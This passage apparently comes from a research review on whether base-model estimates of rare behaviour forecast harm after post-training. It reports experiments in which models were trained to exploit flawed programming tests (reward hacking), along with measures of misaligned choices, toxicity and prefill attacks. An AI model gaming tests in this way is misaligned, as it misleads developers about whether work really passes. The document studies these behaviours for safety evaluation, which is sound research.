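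Step 1 doesn't directly train the donor's reasoning, so that reasoning should still resemble the original model's. The results support this. Under the original model, five-word openings had an average log probability of −15.8 when written by the donor, −28.8 when written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and −44.5 when written by a donor built on a different model. Openings from the matching donor led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

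The original model was GPT-OSS-20b, which is already post-trained, and the experiment involved no reinforcement learning. An earlier post, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reports unexpected difficulty getting reinforcement learning to produce reward hacking, possibly because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one programming problem to another. GPT-OSS models did so much more readily in fine-tuning tests, so the group switched to them. It then taught GPT-OSS-20b to exploit flawed tests by supervised fine-tuning, saving checkpoints along the way. EleutherAI chose this over reinforcement learning because it allowed more experiments, gave a more predictable learning curve and avoided compatibility problems with its reinforcement learning software. The fine-tuning used 14 types of exploit, and the group measured how often the model used ten others. Each prompt contained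 a hint about the flaw. These are the estimates and the rates measured by plain sampling, averaged over all the exploits:

| Checkpoint | Estimate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 0.029% | 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
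| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

The errors are calculated by dividing the measured rates by the estimates. For checkpoints 6 and 25, EleutherAI reports ratios that imply errors ten times larger, evidently by mistake. The estimates can exceed 100% because an average of importance weights has no upper limit.

The estimates became roughly right only once exploits were common enough to count directly. The early errors came from under-coverage. The donor's reasoning tends to mention the exploit almost immediately, so the method measured deliberate hacking, but early in training most real exploits came from innocent reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. Of the 56 exploits found at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Under-coverage is a problem for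 any rare-event method that assumes how the failure will come about.

The trend in the estimates predicted later exploits better than their level did. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. Estimates from Claude's openings gave 0.27 and 0.52, and those from the unrelated donor's openings gave 0.63 and 0.82. The log probability of example exploits, which requires no sampling, gave 0.50 and 0.45, no better than guessing.

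The perfect score rests on 16 cases, six in which the exploit emerged and ten in which it didn't. Most of the ten came from a control model trained on ordinary material, so the task was largely to recognize which model had been trained to exploit tests. Only two were exploits that failed to emerge in the exploit-trained model, and a developer would need to tell cases like these from exploits that do emerge. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is much easier than forecasting the result of a single reinforcement learning run. Calculating the slope also requires several checkpoints, so it gives a warning early in training, and the result doesn't show that an estimate from the starting model alone would have worked.

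Asking the model about the exploit can also give an early warning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained seven open models, most of them instruction-tuned, using reinforcement learning with flawed programming tests. In their main experiment, with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, hacking eventually reached about 65%. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how someone could fool the tests. Other models scored the replies from 0 to 5.

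These scores rose before hacking became frequent, and they predicted later hacking even at checkpoints where the hacking rate was still low. But they measure what a model can explain about an exploit rather than how likely it is to use one. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward that the exploits couldn't earn, hacking subsided but the scores stayed high. Hacking returned quickly after they restored the flawed reward.

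## Do base-model tail estimates forecast later harm better than averages do?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would estimate both tail probabilities and average rates for several base models, post-train them, and check which better predicted the remaining harm. Jones and colleagues compared a forecast from the riskiest prompts with one from the whole distribution, but only to predict further responses from the same model. SimHack's forecasts for new training recipes all started from one model, which was apparently already post-trained.

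Several studies have tracked average rates from the base model through post-training, and their results provide a baseline that forecasts from tail estimates would have to beat.

### How well do averages predict?

Maini and colleagues found that a large difference between base models can vanish after safety training and then come back. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on either ordinary web text or a safer version, in which a language model had rewritten harmful passages to explain the dangers and turned the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons. The standard base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the safety-pretrained one completed 11%. After instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, both rates were near zero.

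After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a harmless set of school math problems, the standard model's rate rose to 38.8%. The safety-pretrained model's rate was 20.0% with the rewritten data alone, and about 8% when pretraining had also marked harmful passages with a special tag. The base models' averages therefore predicted which model would end up safer, though a random guess between two models would be right half the time. The averages after instruction tuning had shown almost no difference between the models.

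Shang, Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a public standard model in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026). They gave that model and the safety-pretrained one the same safety training, then fine-tuned both on GSM8K. The average rate of harmful answers over four sets of harmful requests rose from 2.58% to 14.16% in the standard model and from 0.16% to 0.80% in the safety-pretrained one. Fine-tuning therefore multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about six in the standard model and five in the other. These shifts in log-odds are close to equal, and an equal shift would preserve a base model's advantage. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the 0.16% appears to come from only two harmful answers.

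The models also kept the same order when a fifth of the safety-pretrained model's fine-tuning examples were harmful. That model answered 23.2% of a separate set of harmful questions, while the standard model answered 38.4% of them after fine-tuning on mathematics alone.

Some of this advantage may come from lower ability. The safety-pretrained model averaged 27% on four general tests, compared with 48% for the standard model, and a model that can't write useful instructions will often fail to cause harm. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning meant to remove safeguards, the base model Qwen3-0.6B had a lower harm score than Qwen3-8B because it was less capable, not because it was safer. This is less of a concern for Maini and colleagues' own comparison, in which the two kinds of model did about equally well on general tests.

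Small differences between base models are less likely to last through later training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues introduced the same kinds of safety data from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models saw only text that a classifier had rated safe. With ordinary sampling, the 20% and 60% versions were the safest base models and remained the safest after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 20% version was the safest, and the 60% version no longer matched it. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe base model. This fits an earlier result from Maini and colleagues, in which a model trained only on safe text was worse after fine-tuning than one trained on raw web text (43.8% against 38.8%).

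The advantage of the 20% and 60% versions didn't extend to deliberate attacks. Sam and colleagues used an algorithm to search for text that would make each model comply. With ordinary sampling, the success of these attacks hardly depended on when the safety data had started. They sampled only from the ten most likely tokens at each step, so their figures can't be used to estimate the tail of the full distribution.

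### Eleven versions of one model

The best evidence on how well a ranking of models persists through post-training comes from Tice and colleagues, who measured eleven versions of a model before and after identical post-training. The versions differed in how much text about aligned or misaligned AI they were trained on, and when. The table gives the share of questions on which each of seven versions chose the misaligned action.

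| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI added in the last tenth | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

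Across all eleven versions, the rank correlation between the rates before and after post-training is 0.82. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the wide gap between the six versions with added text about aligned AI and the other five. Among those six, the rank correlation is 0.03, so their base-model rates did not predict which would end up best. With three other system prompts, the correlations are 0.79 for all eleven versions and −0.14 for the six.

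Post-training also raised the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 3.0 in the version with the lowest base rate and lowered them by 1.2 in the version with the highest. Changes in the prompt format between the two stages may explain part of this difference. Tice and colleagues also point out that their post-training data dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their questions covered topics like deception and power-seeking. Even so, the results fit poorly with the idea that post-training shifts every model equally.

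One of the large differences between base models reversed after post-training. Adding text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining raised the base model's rate from 44.7% to 50.8%, but after post-training that model was eight percentage points better than the one trained on ordinary data. When the same kind of text was added only at the end of pretraining, the model was still worse than the ordinary-data one after post-training.

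Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target. The idea comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who reported a similar reversal with mean toxicity in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained versions of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of 3,000 Toxigen prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

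| Share of 4chan text | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

The base model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after either kind of post-training. Across five versions trained with 0% to 20% 4chan text, base toxicity and toxicity after preference training had a rank correlation of −0.7. This is probably because the models trained with 4chan text had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which may give post-training a better target to suppress. Simple classifiers trained on these models' activations separated toxic from harmless text more accurately.

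The average clearly failed here, but this doesn't show that a tail estimate would have done better. The models exposed to 4chan probably also had more toxic outputs on their worst prompts, so a tail estimate might have ranked the models in the same wrong order.

Nearly all these base-model rates are also far above the range that requires rare-event methods. They show that averages can identify large differences in common behavior. It is still unknown how well averages would predict sabotage that a base model attempts once in 100,000 continuations.

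### Models that look equally safe

Safety training can push every model's average so close to zero that later differences between models can't be predicted from it. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared three 1.7-billion-parameter models that almost never complied with direct harmful requests. The models differed under harder attacks, such as when an attacker wrote the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

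The differences were even larger in an artificial world of invented drugs, where the researchers could control everything a small model learned. A request was harmful if it asked which drug would cause an injury. After supervised fine-tuning, all the models refused such requests. Harmless further training then raised the success rate of attacks to 43.2% for a model whose pretraining data had contained no harmful answers, and to 62.0% for one whose data had harmful answers rewritten as warnings. The rate was only 2.2% for a model that had learned to stop and label its own text as safe or unsafe.

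Shang and colleagues compared the standard model with the safety-pretrained one. They also made some closer comparisons by training copies of the standard model with the safety-pretrained one as the teacher.

| 1.7-billion-parameter model | After safety training | After fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Standard, corrected on its own answers by the safety-pretrained model | 0.16% | 5.16% |
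| Standard, taught from the safety-pretrained model's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Standard | 2.58% | 14.16% |

Two models that started with the same average rate ended with rates that differed by more than a factor of six, and the model that started with the third-lowest average became the worst. For the larger Llama-3.2-3B, the version corrected by the safety-pretrained model started with a higher rate than another version (1.70% against 0.55%) but ended with a lower one (11.57% against 18.74%).

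These models are all post-trained, so their results can't answer the question about base models. The results do show why we should also check forecasts against a harder measure than the share of direct requests that a finished assistant answers. At rates this low, a few hundred requests produce only a handful of harmful answers, so much of the apparent ranking may be chance. Estimating each request's elicitation probability might have revealed a difference between the two models that both scored 0.16%, but nobody has published such a test.

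### The case for tails

Models with the same average can have very different tails, and a reward that favors a rare behavior can turn that difference into a large one. The argument depends on models differing in how their risk is spread over prompts. Suppose the log-odds of harm follow a normal distribution across prompts, with mean m and standard deviation s. The risk on the one-in-a-thousand prompt then has log-odds of about m + 3.1s. Here are two hypothetical base models:

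| | m | s | Average rate | Risk on the one-in-a-thousand prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | −6.5 | 1 | about 0.2% | 3% |
| Wide spread | −8 | 2 | about 0.2% | 14% |

The second model is safer than the first on a typical prompt but much more dangerous on its worst prompts, so the two models have nearly the same average.

There is some evidence that real models differ in this way. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on the same kinds of toxic user prompts and scored them all the same way, but the errors of a straight-line forecast varied widely between models. If the tails had all been the same shape, the typical errors should have been more alike.

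### The case for averages

If every model had the same spread s, the average rate and the risk on the worst prompts would both rise with m, so the two measures would rank the models in the same order. A tail estimate would give a better idea of how large the worst risk was, but it wouldn't improve the ranking.

Angell and colleagues tested five assistants and found that drawing 10,000 answers per request, instead of one greedy answer, barely changed their safety ranking. It only separated Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, which had tied. But this may be because models from different companies differ so much in overall safety that differences in spread hardly matter. The comparison also included no base models.

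Averages can also be estimated much more precisely than tail probabilities from the same number of outputs. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling used 313,000 outputs for 313 requests. A tester who instead drew one answer to each of 313,000 varied prompts would get about 31 harmful answers even if the average rate were only one in 10,000.

The noise in a tail forecast is also greatest for the models where the forecast matters most. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that, for large samples, the error of Jones and colleagues' method separates into parts. One part is random noise from having only a few extreme prompts:

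noise = (slope of the tail) × ξ.

The slope is how quickly the risk score rises as prompts get rarer, and ξ is a random number with the same distribution for every model. If one model's slope is twice another's, this part of its forecast error is typically twice as large.

### What would a fair comparison need?

Both predictors should get the same amount of compute, including what is used to build a proposal model and run the judge. Comparing an elaborate tail estimate with an average from a hundred samples would be unfair. With equal compute, the average could cover many more prompts, and its plain samples would already reveal moderately rare behavior.

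The study should include base models with equal averages but different tails. Researchers could create pairs by adding a little text at the end of pretraining, so that one model has a slight tendency toward sabotage in many situations and the other has a strong tendency in a few. The models in each pair should also be equally capable, because of the problem *TamperBench* found.

A study that used only pairs of base models matched on their average rates would favor the tail estimate, because the average couldn't predict any difference within a pair. Researchers would also need base models that differ in ordinary ways, such as in data and size. They could use the matched pairs to test whether a tail estimate can add information, then use the ordinary models to measure how often it does.

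Every base model should then go through several kinds of post-training. Tice and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and preference training. A study should add reinforcement learning with a flawed reward, where the case for tails is strongest, and fine-tuning on harmless data, where averages have had some success. It should also run each recipe several times, because with a single run researchers could mistake chance variation for a failure of the forecast. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) plots the lowest and highest harm scores among five models fine-tuned the same way, to show how much chance alone can change the result.

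The main outcome should be a tail measure, such as the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 prompts. The prompts and judge should differ from those used for the forecast. If the judge were the same, its tendency to wrongly flag a certain style of answer could inflate both the tail estimate and the outcome, making the forecast look more accurate than it was. The study should also report the average rate after post-training, because a developer may care about both.

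Finally, the researchers should commit to their predictions before post-training begins. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on this. The paper predicts the effects of fine-tuning by averaging a model's activations on the new training data and adding that average to its activations during a test. It reports results from whichever strength of addition worked best. For one data set, the method predicted that Qwen3-14B would name pandas as its favorite animal 25.8% of the time, which looks like a good forecast because the actual rate rose from 13.4% to 30.0% after fine-tuning.

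Other predictions were far off even with the best setting. The predicted rate for naming Ronald Reagan as a favorite leader was 22.0%, but the actual rate was 98.4%. For unsafe answers, the two data sets with the highest predicted rates had the lowest actual rates. The study compared average predictions with average outcomes, so it did not test tail estimates. But a tail estimate has even more settings to choose, such as the threshold and the number of extreme prompts, and a researcher who chose them after seeing the outcomes could make almost any estimate look good.

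The most useful analysis would test whether adding the tail estimate improves on predictions made from the average. The researchers could predict later harm from the average alone, then from the average and the tail estimate together, and compare the errors on base models they had not used to fit either prediction. A tail estimate that is informative on its own could still fail this test if it only repeated information already in the average.

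### How noise can cancel the advantage

In a hypothetical example, researchers compare many pairs of base models. In each pair, one model's true tail probability is three times the other's, and that model always becomes the more dangerous one after post-training. The average rate identifies the more dangerous model in only 75% of pairs, but the researchers can measure it almost exactly.

The tail can't be measured exactly, so we assume each estimate's error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with the standard deviation shown in the table.

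| Typical error of a tail estimate | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 97% |
| Factor of 3 | 76% |
| Factor of 10 | 63% |

The otherwise perfect predictor is no better than the average when its typical error is a factor of three, and clearly worse when it is a factor of ten. Many published methods have errors at least this large. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for exact harmful sentences, for example, were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The effect of an error depends on its size relative to the difference between the models, so an error of a factor of ten would matter little if the tail probabilities differed by a factor of a thousand. An error that affected both models equally would not affect the comparison.

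The study would also have to be large. If the tail estimate ordered 85% of pairs correctly and the average 75%, and their mistakes were unrelated, researchers would need about 250 independent pairs, or 500 models, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Tice and colleagues' full pretraining runs each took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, so most groups could not train 500 such models. Adding a billion tokens to the end of an existing run would take about 36 hours per model, or 18,000 hours for all 500, assuming that time is proportional to the number of tokens.

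Post-training would then take most of the compute. Supervised fine-tuning on the four billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used would take roughly 145 hours per model, or about 73,000 hours for each recipe. The saving in pretraining also has a drawback. In their experiments, a low misalignment rate produced at the very end of pretraining lasted less well than one produced by text added throughout, so some of the base models would have to differ from the start of pretraining.
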